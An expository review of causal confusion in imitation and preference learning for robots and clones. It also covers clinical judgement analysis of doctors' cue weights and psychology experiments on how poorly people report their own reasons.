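The network that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot (by ±5.72 and ±2.55), so that difference may be partly due to chance. De Haan and colleagues attribute the result to causal misidentification, which is plausible because the recent path shows what the driver was just doing. Wang's team had not set out to find which cues the networks relied on.

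De Haan and colleagues tried to find the nuisance cue with statistical tests in MountainCar, where the expert's action had two real causes. The nuisance cue, the previous action, carried 0.654 bits of information about the current action, while the real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707, so simple correlation could not separate them. A standard method of causal discovery checks whether a cue still carries information once everything about the previous moment is known. By this measure, none of the three carried more than 0.027 bits. In a simulation with fixed physics, the previous moment already determines where the car is now, so the expert appeared to use none of the cues.

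### One network for every set of cues

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose begins by training a single network to imitate the expert from any set of cues. Let $G$ be a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each cue the network may use. The policy for that set is

$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi(x \odot G,\ G)$$

where $x \odot G$ is the case with every excluded cue set to zero, and $f_\phi$ is the network with its adjustable numbers $\phi$. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish a hidden cue from one whose value happens to be zero. During training they draw $G$ at random, again and again. The network thus learns to do what it can with only the brake light, with only the view of the road, and so on.

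They then have to find the right set. For UpNDown, they described each picture with 50 numbers, which makes $2^{50}$ sets, or about a thousand trillion. To avoid testing them all, they give each cue a weight and assume that the merit of a set is the sum of the weights of its cues. A trial of one set then provides evidence about every cue at once, and there are only 50 weights to estimate. They collect the evidence in one of two ways:

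- **Expert queries.** They let the network act with randomly chosen sets of cues and look for situations in which different sets lead to very different actions. They ask the expert what it would do in those situations, and favour the sets that agree with its answers.
- **Trial in the environment.** They let the network act with one set of cues for a whole episode and record the total score. They repeat this many times, drawing sets with promising cues more often as the evidence builds up.

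The expert queries work on the same principle as the five paper patients.

In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods found the correct set of inputs, which included the real causes and left out the previous action. With only tens of episodes of trials in the environment, the clone performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries closed part of the performance gap.

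De Haan and colleagues compared their queries with DAgger, the most widely used way of learning from an expert who is still available. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added. Suppose a clone that relies on the brake light rolls towards a pedestrian with the light off. The expert answers that it would brake, which gives the learner an example in which braking is right and the light is off. After enough such examples, the clone will stop relying on the light, without anyone having to identify the light as the problem. But DAgger needed hundreds of queries to get good scores in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper, which is more than any doctor will answer. The new method used far fewer in both.

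Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. Trials in the games did work. In Pong and UpNDown, the clone caught up with a comparable clone that had no number on its screen, and in Enduro it improved considerably. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to copy a doctor, because prescribing has no running score. The learner would have to wait years to see which patients had heart attacks, and some patients would be on the wrong treatment in the meantime.

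The method also needs separable cues, like the columns in a file of patients. No single pixel in Pong represents the ball, so de Haan and colleagues had another network summarise each picture in 30 or 50 numbers, each of which should ideally stand for one thing in the picture. To see how much separation mattered, they mixed the three inputs of MountainCar so that each new input contained some of all three. After 20 expert queries, the clone with mixed inputs scored −165, against −140 for the clone with separate ones. With 30 trial episodes, the scores were −145 and −137.

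Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that separable cues aren't necessary. They built the same kind of search into a controller for a simulated two-armed robot that has to pass a cube from one arm to the other. During training, six other cubes lay on the table. When the team removed them, an ordinary clone's performance dropped drastically, even though fewer objects should make the task easier. The clone that searched for the right inputs did substantially better.

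They also prove that the function linking the causes to the action is well defined even when the inputs influence one another. But in practice, if every input contains some information about the distracting cubes, no choice of inputs will exclude the cubes and keep everything else. The simulation suggests that an imperfect separation can still help a lot.

### Clones that repeat the last action

In the experiments of 2019, the misleading cue was always the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that this cue accounts for many of the failures engineers had reported. They describe a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A program that always predicts a repeat of the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the light changes. When that program drives, it repeats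 its own last action, so it stays stopped at the light.

The program can often infer the last action from two successive images, even if it doesn't receive that action as an input. Wen and colleagues expect problems whenever the last action can be inferred and the expert's actions tend to repeat. Medical records meet both conditions. Most prescriptions for a long-term drug repeat the previous one, so a clone that always renewed the prescription would look very accurate, but it would keep renewing even after a patient developed a serious side effect.

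Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots, including Hopper. The clones received the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds. They therefore needed two successive observations to work out the speeds, and those observations also revealed the previous action. To measure how much the clones copied their own previous actions, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its last nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started to move.

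Even so, in five of the six tasks, clones given two observations did better than clones given one, though the difference in Hopper was tiny. The second observation made it easier to copy the previous action, but it also gave useful information about speed, so simply discarding it would have been a mistake.

Their solution removes only the harmful information about the expert's previous action. The clone condenses its observations into a summary and chooses its action from that. A second network tries to recover the expert's previous action from the summary, and training penalises the clone when the second network succeeds. Used alone, this penalty removes too much, because a good driver's previous action helps predict the next one. So the second network also receives the expert's current action. The penalty then applies only to information about the previous action that the current action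 doesn't already supply.

In Hopper, this raised the clone's error in predicting the expert on held-out data from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths, but it also raised the clone's score from 293 to 683. A further penalty on the amount of information in the summary raised the score to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. When Wen and colleagues ran de Haan's method on the same task, it scored only 145, which they attribute to its need for separable cues. Their own remedy instead requires the engineer to know already that the previous action is the nuisance cue. It also brought no significant improvement when the clones worked from images.

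A clone that acts badly hasn't necessarily picked the wrong cue, though. Tagor and colleagues gave a behavioural clone the correct cues for steering a robot through a maze. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze and 71.2% in a large one. In a maze for a humanoid robot, where a successful run took more than a thousand steps, it reached only 30.8%. Small errors added up until the clone was in situations the expert had never encountered, where its training didn't help. To diagnose causal misidentification, researchers need a comparison in which only the cues change.

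### Learning from preferences

Some learners never copy actions. They see pairs of performances, together with a record of which one somebody preferred, and infer what that person values. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how this goes wrong. The learner looks for a scoring rule $r$ that makes the recorded preferences likely, on the assumption that

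$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

It then practises until it finds behaviour to which $r$ gives a high score. Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks and 52,326 pairs for each. They checked the learned rule on new pairs, and then compared a robot trained on that rule with one trained on the true rule:

| Task | New pairs judged correctly | Success with the learned rule | Success with the true rule |
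|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was weakly correlated with good performance in the training pairs, and spinning let the robot move far faster than in any of them. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, including the speeds, performance improved drastically.

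The same fix didn't work for feeding, because the learner had misunderstood a cue that mattered. The true rule depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. In almost all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so "further back is better" fitted nearly as well as "closer is better". The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. A correct list of the cues the expert used would not have prevented this, because the learner also has to work out how to use each cue.

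Tien and colleagues then hid the food from the learner, which could still see the spoon. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true rule succeeded 99% of the time, also without seeing the food. A robot can therefore need more information to learn what somebody wants than to do it.

The learner failed at the scratching task even when it had all the relevant information and perfectly consistent preferences to learn from. It did much better once it received an extra input recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The learner could have worked this out from contact, position and force, but did not. If experts also think in terms of such combinations, a learner may need their concepts as well as the raw data, just as a junior doctor may know every reading on a chart and still not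 see that the patient is getting worse.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) links these errors to a better-known one in the video game CoinRun. It reports that the coin in the game's training levels was always on the right, so programs could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

### More than a million episodes

These accidental correlations can remain even in a very large collection of demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" to three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. The instruction occurs in one part of the collection, but all three policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part.

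They then produced the error deliberately on a real robot. They further trained a policy called $\pi_0$ on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different camera angle. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at the first instruction's angle, it carried out the first instruction. The policy had learned to use the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the way such collections come about. Separate teams each film a few tasks in their own rooms, and someone puts the results together. Suppose there are two equally large parts with no instructions and no camera angles in common. Xing and colleagues measure how closely instruction and angle go together on a scale from 0, when knowing one gives no information about the other, to 1, when each determines the other. For this collection the value is

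$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the variety within the parts, found by adding up the entropy, in bits, of the instructions and of the angles in each part. With one instruction and one angle in each part, $C$ is 0 and the value is 1. With eight equally common instructions and eight equally common angles in each part, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so $C$ is 12 and the value falls to 0.25. Filming a million more episodes of the same sort would leave it where it was.

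They recommend more variety within each part and, above all, some overlap between the parts, such as the same tasks filmed from both angles. The advice also applies to pooling records from two hospitals. If the hospitals see different patients and prescribe differently, a clone could learn to prescribe according to the layout of each hospital's form.

Discarding some demonstrations can be enough to stop a robot from relying on the wrong cue. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. The two movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared mostly against one background colour. The method traces a robot's failures to the demonstrations that contributed to them. It identified the horizontal pulls against a white background, and after the researchers rebalanced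 the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was the correct cue. Both methods need a record of successes and failures, so they are of little use where nobody can say which decisions were right.

### Teachers who point out what matters

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach by asking the teacher to show the robot which objects matter. Before demonstrating a task, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects, and during the demonstration says things like "pick up the cup". Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns to act from these masked images and is also trained to keep track of the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same information from the full images,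 so that the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table during training. When the block was in the middle, the robot with this extra guidance almost always picked it up after 120 demonstrations. Robots trained by the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Dai and colleagues also ran a study in which ten students taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each student taught for five minutes with markers and speech, giving about nine demonstrations, and for five minutes by demonstration alone, giving about eleven. Robots trained with the markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioural cloning.

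Avoiding nuisance cues doesn't explain all of this large difference. The cup was always in the same place at the start, yet the ordinary clone failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for the other. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the precise positions that the markers supply. The sample was also small, and eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before, which may have helped them guess what information a robot needs.

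When a teacher marks the objects that matter, the robot is again relying on her self-report of what influenced her. Dai and colleagues assume that people act only on the relevant features and can identify them, though they concede that a teacher may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. The assumption is fairly safe for making coffee, because anyone who understands the task can see that the cup and the machine matter, without any special insight into her own mind. But a doctor who marked family history as important would be making a claim about her own judgement, and many of the Plymouth doctors got such claims wrong.

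Leaving out a cue that she uses would do more harm than marking one that she doesn't. Given enough varied cases, the learner can discover that a marked cue makes no difference, but it can't use an unmarked cue any more than one missing from the file, and may attribute that cue's influence to a correlated one. It would be safer to treat her marks as a first guess and ask her about a few paper patients who differ only in something she left unmarked.

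Other researchers avoid asking the teacher anything, as in *GABRIL* (2025), which uses the demonstrator's gaze to steer the clone away from irrelevant features.

### Experts with known inputs

De Haan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues copied programs they had trained themselves, and Tien and colleagues generated their preferences from a scoring rule they already had. This is why they could be so confident that a clone had learned the wrong causes. For example, the researchers knew that the Pong expert didn't rely on the number on the screen, because they had added the number themselves.

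Programs can also answer far more queries than human experts can. For one of the six robots, Wen and colleagues allowed DAgger 500,000 queries. A doctor would tire long before that, and might start to decide differently because of the questions.

Human students taught the coffee task, but Dai and colleagues judged their robots by whether the cup ended up under the machine, so they didn't need to check that a robot relied on the same information as its teacher. When a clone copies a doctor's prescriptions, there may be no list of the inputs she actually used and no agreed right answer to judge the clone against.

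## Recovering a clinician's cue weights from judged cases

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to infer which cues a doctor uses from her judgements, a method called judgement analysis or policy capturing. The doctors usually judge invented patients, whose details the researcher can vary independently, which avoids much of the problem of correlated cues. The researcher then statistically estimates the weight of each cue from a doctor's decisions, and these weights are called her captured policy.

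### From marks to weights

The researcher first chooses a judgement that can be rated on a scale, such as how likely the doctor is to prescribe a drug, and then chooses the cues. Each cue needs a range narrow enough that it can't determine the judgement alone. A computer generates the patients by assigning cue values at random. Harries had her program generate many sets of patients for each task and kept one in which no two cues correlated by as much as 0.2.

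The doctor rates every patient, and rates some twice, which shows how consistent she is. In the earlier studies that Harries reviews, the two sets of ratings typically correlated at about .7, but the correlations in one study by Einhorn ranged from .19 to .93.

The researcher then uses regression to fit a weighted sum, like Hoffman's, to each doctor's marks separately. The weights can't be compared directly, because one cue may be in millimoles per litre and another in degrees of obesity. So the researcher converts each weight $b_i$ to a standardised weight:

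$$\beta_i = b_i\,\frac{s_i}{s_Y}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of cue $i$ across the patients and $s_Y$ is that of the marks. A weight of .4 means that when the cue rises by one of its standard deviations, the predicted mark rises by .4 of its own.

Suppose a doctor marks eight patients who differ in three cues:

| Cholesterol (mmol/l) | Attitude to treatment | Smoking | Chance of prescribing |
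|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | opposed | none | 20% |
| 7 | opposed | heavy | 10% |
| 7 | requesting | none | 30% |
| 7 | requesting | heavy | 40% |
| 8 | opposed | none | 60% |
| 8 | opposed | heavy | 50% |
| 8 | requesting | none | 90% |
| 8 | requesting | heavy | 60% |

The marks average 65% for the four patients with the higher cholesterol and 25% for the other four, so cholesterol gets a $b$ of 40. The same subtraction gives 20 for attitude and −10 for smoking. Each cue splits the patients evenly into zeros and ones, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the marks is about 24. Multiplying each $b$ by 0.5 and dividing by 24 gives standardised weights of .83, .42 and −.21. The formula's fit ($R^2$) is 91%.

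Harries counts a cue as used if its weight differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. In this example, cholesterol passes easily, attitude only just passes, and smoking fails. Smoking would have passed if the doctor had marked eighty patients in the same pattern, so a cue that fails this test may still be used in our sense.

The method grew out of the lens model of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who argued in 1952 that people judge what they can't observe from cues that are imperfectly related to it. His diagram resembles light passing through a lens: lines fan out from the true state of affairs to the cues, and converge again on the judgement. When the true outcomes are known, a researcher can fit one formula to them and another to the doctor's judgements, and compare the two:

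$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The correlation between her judgements and the outcomes, $r_a$, depends on how well the cues predict the outcomes ($R_e$), how well they predict her judgements ($R_s$), and how closely the predictions of the two formulas agree ($G$). It also depends on $C$, the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and judgements that the formulas don't predict. If $C$ is zero, $R_e$ is .6 and $R_s$ is .7, then $r_a$ is only .42 even for a doctor with perfectly chosen weights ($G = 1$).

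*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (2016) fits both formulas, one to nurses' risk assessments and one to the patients' actual condition, and finds that the weights differ. To reproduce a doctor's decisions, a learner needs only the formula fitted to the doctor's judgements, and most clinical studies fit only that one.

### About four cues out of thirteen

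The 130 patients with raised cholesterol were the first of three sets that Harries showed to the Plymouth doctors. In the other two, the doctors marked how likely they were to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine, or hormone replacement therapy (HRT) for the menopause. In a later study, 36 family doctors in Cornwall judged the same 100 patients twice, first marking how likely they were to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug and then the patient's risk of coronary heart disease.

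| Judgement | Doctors | Patients | Cues | Consistency (correlation) | Fit ($R^2$) | Cues used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drug, Plymouth | 33 | 130 | 13 | .35 | .42 | 4 |
| Migraine prevention | 34 | 130 | 13 | .71 | .64 | 4 |
| HRT | 12 | 130 | 13 | .30 | .47 | 4 |
| Lipid-lowering drug, Cornwall | 36 | 100 | 12 | .52 | .52 | 4 |
| Risk of heart disease, Cornwall | 36 | 100 | 12 | .62 | .53 | 5 |

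The Plymouth doctors saw their first 30 patients again about ten months later, while the Cornish doctors saw theirs again at the end of the same session. Only six doctors repeated the HRT task, so the consistency figure for that task is rough.

No formula can predict the part of a mark that the doctor wouldn't repeat, so the fits are better than they look. If a doctor's judgements of risk correlate .62 when she judges the same patients twice, about 62% of the variation is repeatable, and a formula that accounts for 53% has captured most of it. Some of the 53% is luck, because twelve cues would account for about 12% of the variation in 100 random marks. This is partly why the fit in the Plymouth lipid task is higher than the doctors' consistency. The doctors also seem to have judged less consistently at first, since leaving out the first 30 patients raised the fit to .49.

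The number of cues doctors used ranged from one to eight across the Plymouth tasks. Doctors who spent longer on each patient did not use more cues. Earlier studies found similar limits. Judges with 64 cues available used six to nine, and judges with 19 used one to six in one study and up to ten in another.

A learner may therefore need only a short list of cues to copy any one doctor, but the list differs from doctor to doctor. Cholesterol influenced 31 of the 33 Plymouth doctors, diabetes 22 and the patient's attitude 16. Smoking made 11 doctors less likely to prescribe and 3 more likely. A learner who pooled all the doctors' judgments would find a small negative average weight for smoking, which would describe hardly any of them.

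The Cornish results show that one doctor can also use a cue in opposite ways for two different judgments. Smoking raised the judged risk of heart disease for 32 of the 36 doctors, but it made eleven of them less likely to prescribe and only three more likely. Their marks for risk and for prescribing correlated only .22 on average. Many doctors withheld the drug from patients they considered high-risk, often because the patient had low cholesterol for the group, smoked, or opposed treatment. A learner who copied the doctors' risk assessments would therefore predict their prescriptions poorly.

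*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (2018) reports a milder version of this among Irish family doctors judging patients with chronic low back pain. The doctors gave more weight to mobility and current pain when judging severity, and more to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. The formulas accounted for 78% of the variation in the severity judgements and 71% in the risk judgements.

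### Ulcers and biopsies

Many experts, like Hoffman's psychologist D, say they respond to patterns of signs. In 1968 Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer tested this on nine radiologists. Each radiologist read 96 descriptions of gastric ulcers that combined seven X-ray signs, and rated how likely each ulcer was to be malignant. They rated every description twice.

The descriptions covered every possible combination of signs, so Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer could use analysis of variance to separate the effect of each sign alone from the effects of particular combinations. Many of the radiologists responded to some combinations, but the effects of single signs, added together, accounted for roughly 90% of the consistent variation in a typical radiologist's ratings. For the radiologist who relied on combinations most, the largest effect of any one combination accounted for about 3%.

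These shares may understate how much combinations matter. Suppose a radiologist calls an ulcer malignant only when two signs are both present, and each sign is present in half the cases. His rule depends entirely on the combination, but the separate effects of the two signs account for two-thirds of the variation in his answers. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence that an expert simply adds up the signs.

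The radiologists also disagreed with one another. The median correlation between two radiologists' ratings was .38. Because they rated identical lists of signs, the disagreement can't have come from one radiologist seeing something on a film that another missed. Those whose own ratings were consistent must have weighted or combined the signs differently.

The lens equation helps to explain the result that Dawes cited from Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* uses the study as its example of a typical lens model study. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, reports that the pathologists' overall ratings had virtually zero correlation with survival, although the features they had coded did predict it. $R_e$ was therefore well above zero, so the failure must have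 come from how the pathologists weighted the cues or from inconsistency.

A coded feature isn't always a raw input, so such records don't by themselves show that pathologists should supply the features and a machine should do the rest. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, radiologists looked at difficult chest films with invented clinical histories. Some histories suggested bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, and others suggested a normal patient. The histories changed both the diagnoses and the features the radiologists reported seeing.

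Einhorn's pathologists may likewise have coded features to fit their overall impression. That would hardly explain his result, because an impression unrelated to survival should have made the codes worse predictors. But a learner who assumes that an expert's judgement starts from her written findings may be mistaken, because the judgement may already have shaped those findings.

### How the cases shape the weights

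A weight depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Suppose the eight patients in the example had cholesterol levels of 7 and 7.5 instead of 7 and 8, and the doctor responded to each unit of cholesterol, and to attitude, exactly as before. Cholesterol's weight would fall from .83 to .60, and attitude's would rise from .42 to .60. Harries kept cholesterol between 6.5 and 8, so we can infer little from its weight about patients outside that range.

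The finding that doctors use about four cues depends on the number of patients as well. For the Plymouth lipid task, the standard error of a weight was roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{n-k-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58}{116}} \approx 0.07$$

with $n = 130$ patients and $k = 13$ cues. A cue therefore needed a weight of about .14 to count as used. If a doctor's marks had a standard deviation of 20 points, a yes/no cue that split the patients evenly would have to change her mark by nearly six points. A cue with a true weight of .10 would pass the test less than three times in ten. Errors go the other way too: a doctor who ignored nine of the cues had a 37% chance of appearing to use at least one of them.

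Few doctors will judge a thousand patients, so a formula fitted to their judgements may fit partly by chance. The best protection is to test the formula on patients not used to fit it. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, report that formulas fitted to rheumatologists' judgements accounted for 88% of the variation in their judgements of new patients.

When cues are correlated, regression can greatly underestimate how many an expert uses. Harries describes a study by Phelps and Shanteau of experienced livestock judges. With the cues correlated, as they are in real animals, the regression showed the judges using three cues at most. When the researchers made the cues independent, the same judges used between nine and eleven. This is a serious exception to the idea that experts use only a few cues, though judging pigs may be quite different from treating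 patients.

Making the cues independent produces patients whom a doctor would rarely meet. Harries suggests that an expert may normally recognise a familiar group of signs from one or two of them. If the signs no longer go together, those one or two may be all that affects her answer, so the number four could be low partly because of the design. Researchers who use real patients avoid this problem but can't separate the cues as well.

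A captured policy also can't include a cue that the researcher left out. After the first study, a few Plymouth doctors said that in practice they would want to know how much the patient drank. Harries added drinking to the cases in the Cornish study, and it influenced eight of the 36 doctors, making three more likely to prescribe and five less likely. A family doctor who has known a patient for years may respond to many other cues that no researcher would think to include.

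Rare cues are especially easy to miss. Luchins borrows an example from the psychologists Grove and Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a horse will win today's race, but a regular at the track knows that it broke its leg this morning. A sensible researcher wouldn't include "broken leg" among the cues, and if she did, it would almost never vary across cases. Doctors know many such exceptions, and a learner who has only their cue weights will miss them.

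### Paper patients and real ones

A doctor may also judge a written description of a patient differently from the patient in person. Kirwan and colleagues tested this by having rheumatologists judge the severity of patients' arthritis at their clinics and then, some weeks later, judge it again from the same patients' details on paper. In a typical case the two sets of judgements correlated at .9. Judgements about middle-ear infections matched less well. Harries reports agreement of .45 between diagnoses of real patients and diagnoses made on paper, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

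She adds that the doctors in both studies may have recorded their real patients on standard forms, which could have made the consultations more like the paper task. Morrell and Roland found that how often doctors referred 21 paper patients to specialists correlated poorly with how often they referred patients in practice. That result is hard to interpret because the mix of paper patients may have differed from the mix those doctors usually saw.

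Even a correlation of .9 between marks doesn't show that the doctor used the same cues both times, since different weights can produce similar marks. Fenichel and others compared the cues themselves and found that doctors used much the same ones for paper patients as for real ones, though Harries points out that the researchers don't mention matching the two groups of patients. Kirwan himself stressed that each new set of paper patients must be checked separately, at a meeting on judgement analysis in Leeds described in the Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis* (2002). This seems right, since a description of swollen joints probably leaves out less than a description of an eardrum.

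### Adding up or checking one at a time

Weighted sums suggest a doctor who considers every cue and lets a good sign make up for a bad one. She may do nothing of the kind. Dhami and Harries (2001), in *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, compared regression with a much simpler account of how doctors decide whether to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug. The simpler account, called the matching heuristic, works as follows:

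1. Rank the cues by how closely each goes with the doctor's decisions to prescribe.
2. For each cue, find the value that most favours prescribing, such as "yes" for diabetes.
3. Check a new patient's first cue. If it has that value, prescribe and stop.
4. Otherwise check the next cue, up to a maximum number that is fitted to each doctor.
5. If no cue has matched by then, don't prescribe.

Dhami and Harries found that the two models fitted the doctors' decisions about equally well. In both models, the doctors appeared to use few cues and to differ from one another. We cannot tell from either fit whether a doctor weighs the evidence or stops at the first good reason to prescribe.

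The models are hard to separate because adding up points can produce exactly the same decisions as a sequence of checks. Luchins gives a two-step rule that junior doctors might follow when they suspect a heart attack. They first check the heart tracing for a certain abnormality in its ST segment, and admit the patient to coronary care if they find it. Otherwise, they admit the patient only if chest pain is the main complaint and there is at least one other abnormality. If there are five other possible abnormalities, the doctors would make the same decision for every patient by giving 10 points for the ST abnormality, 5 for chest pain as the main complaint and 1 for each other abnormality, and admitting anyone with at least 6 points.

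The difference matters to a learner when the two models agree about most patients but not all. A doctor who checks cholesterol first and prescribes whenever it is high will prescribe to a man with high cholesterol who opposes treatment. A weighted sum fitted to her decisions may wrongly predict that she won't, because his opposition cancels out his cholesterol. If such patients are rare in the record, the sum will fit well and still be wrong about them. To tell the models apart, the learner needs patients whose first cue favours prescribing and whose other cues all count against it.

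At the Leeds meeting, Frank Kee presented models of how 50 practitioners managed asthma in an emergency department. Simple rules that used one cue at a time did worse than regression at reproducing the answers on which more than 75% of consultants agreed. This tests whether a model gives good medical answers more than whether it describes the practitioners accurately, so it doesn't contradict Dhami and Harries.

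Einhorn's three pathologists are another exception, because a rule other than a weighted sum best fitted the judgments of all three. Later accounts differ on which rule it was. Harries's thesis describes it as conjunctive, meaning that every sign must be high to produce a high rating. Her account of the Leeds meeting describes it as disjunctive, so that one high sign is enough. A learner who confused the two rules would use the right cues but make very different decisions from the pathologists.

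### Learning from the weights

Captured policies can help people who are trying to judge alike. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians selecting patients for an international trial of arthritis treatment. They had agreed on the criteria, but their judgements of 90 paper patients correlated only .63. After they spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail, the correlation on new patients was .64. They then spent an hour going over graphs of the weights in each other's captured policies, and the correlation rose to .76. Seeing the weights apparently helped when discussing the decisions had not, although they had also had more practice by then.

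In another clinic, three doctors could see all three of their captured policies and the judgement each policy predicted for every arriving patient. Over three months, the correlation between two of the doctors' policies, when applied to the same patients, rose from .54 to .99.

Judgement analysis can also show whether a person learning by imitation is acquiring the expert's weights. Kirwan and colleagues mention a trainee in general practice whose captured policy shifted over six months until it was close to her trainer's. Matching a trainer's weights is worthwhile only if those weights are good. Feedback about weights also doesn't reliably improve treatment. The Brunswik Society report describes work by Petra Denig, who gave doctors feedback on how they prescribed for asthma. Their prescribing improved in the Netherlands, where they also received information about the task itself, but the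 effects were relatively negative in Norway and Sweden, where they didn't.

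## Laboratory experiments on explaining one's own choices

Fitting a captured policy takes a hundred or more judgements from each doctor. Asking her which cues she uses would be much quicker, but that only helps if she knows. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge in experiments, mostly on students and shoppers. To be able to check people's answers, they change one thing for some participants, see whether it affects their choices, and then ask them whether it did.

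Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this sort and added several of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When you recall your mother's maiden name, for example, it comes to you, and you can't say how. Nisbett and Wilson thought that we form an opinion of a person or a party in much the same way, but that we can then offer an explanation for it. They thought we get this explanation by asking ourselves what would plausibly cause such an opinion, rather than by remembering what did.

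### Stockings, detergents and two cords

In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but the 52 participants chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, and many seemed to find the question strange. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.

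People can also overlook an influence that they remember. In another of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

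When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But this may not show insight into how they chose their answers. Nobody reported an influence on some of the eight answers, while for others far more students reported one than the pairs were estimated to have influenced, up to 2.44 times as many.

Still, if 10% would have said "Tide" without the word pair, about half of the students who said it after learning the pair would have said it anyway, and their own explanations, such as "my mother uses Tide," may well be true. Nobody can tell which students these were, because each named a detergent only once.

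A much older experiment gives a clearer example of a false explanation. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me," and a professor of psychology described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

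Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. But before giving the real hint, Maier had also shown some people a decoy, in which he twirled a weight on a cord. He had found that this did not help. Everyone who saw both said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had played no part. So even the people who correctly named the real hint may have done so only because it seemed a likely cause.

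Readers of fiction made the opposite mistake by crediting something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, some a physical description of the baby, and some both. The omissions made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected readers, with averages differing by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the emotional impact.

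The same thing happened when students watched a documentary while somebody ran a power saw in the hall. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Students who watched a badly focused version were more accurate. The poor focus didn't affect their ratings either, and only 27% said it had.

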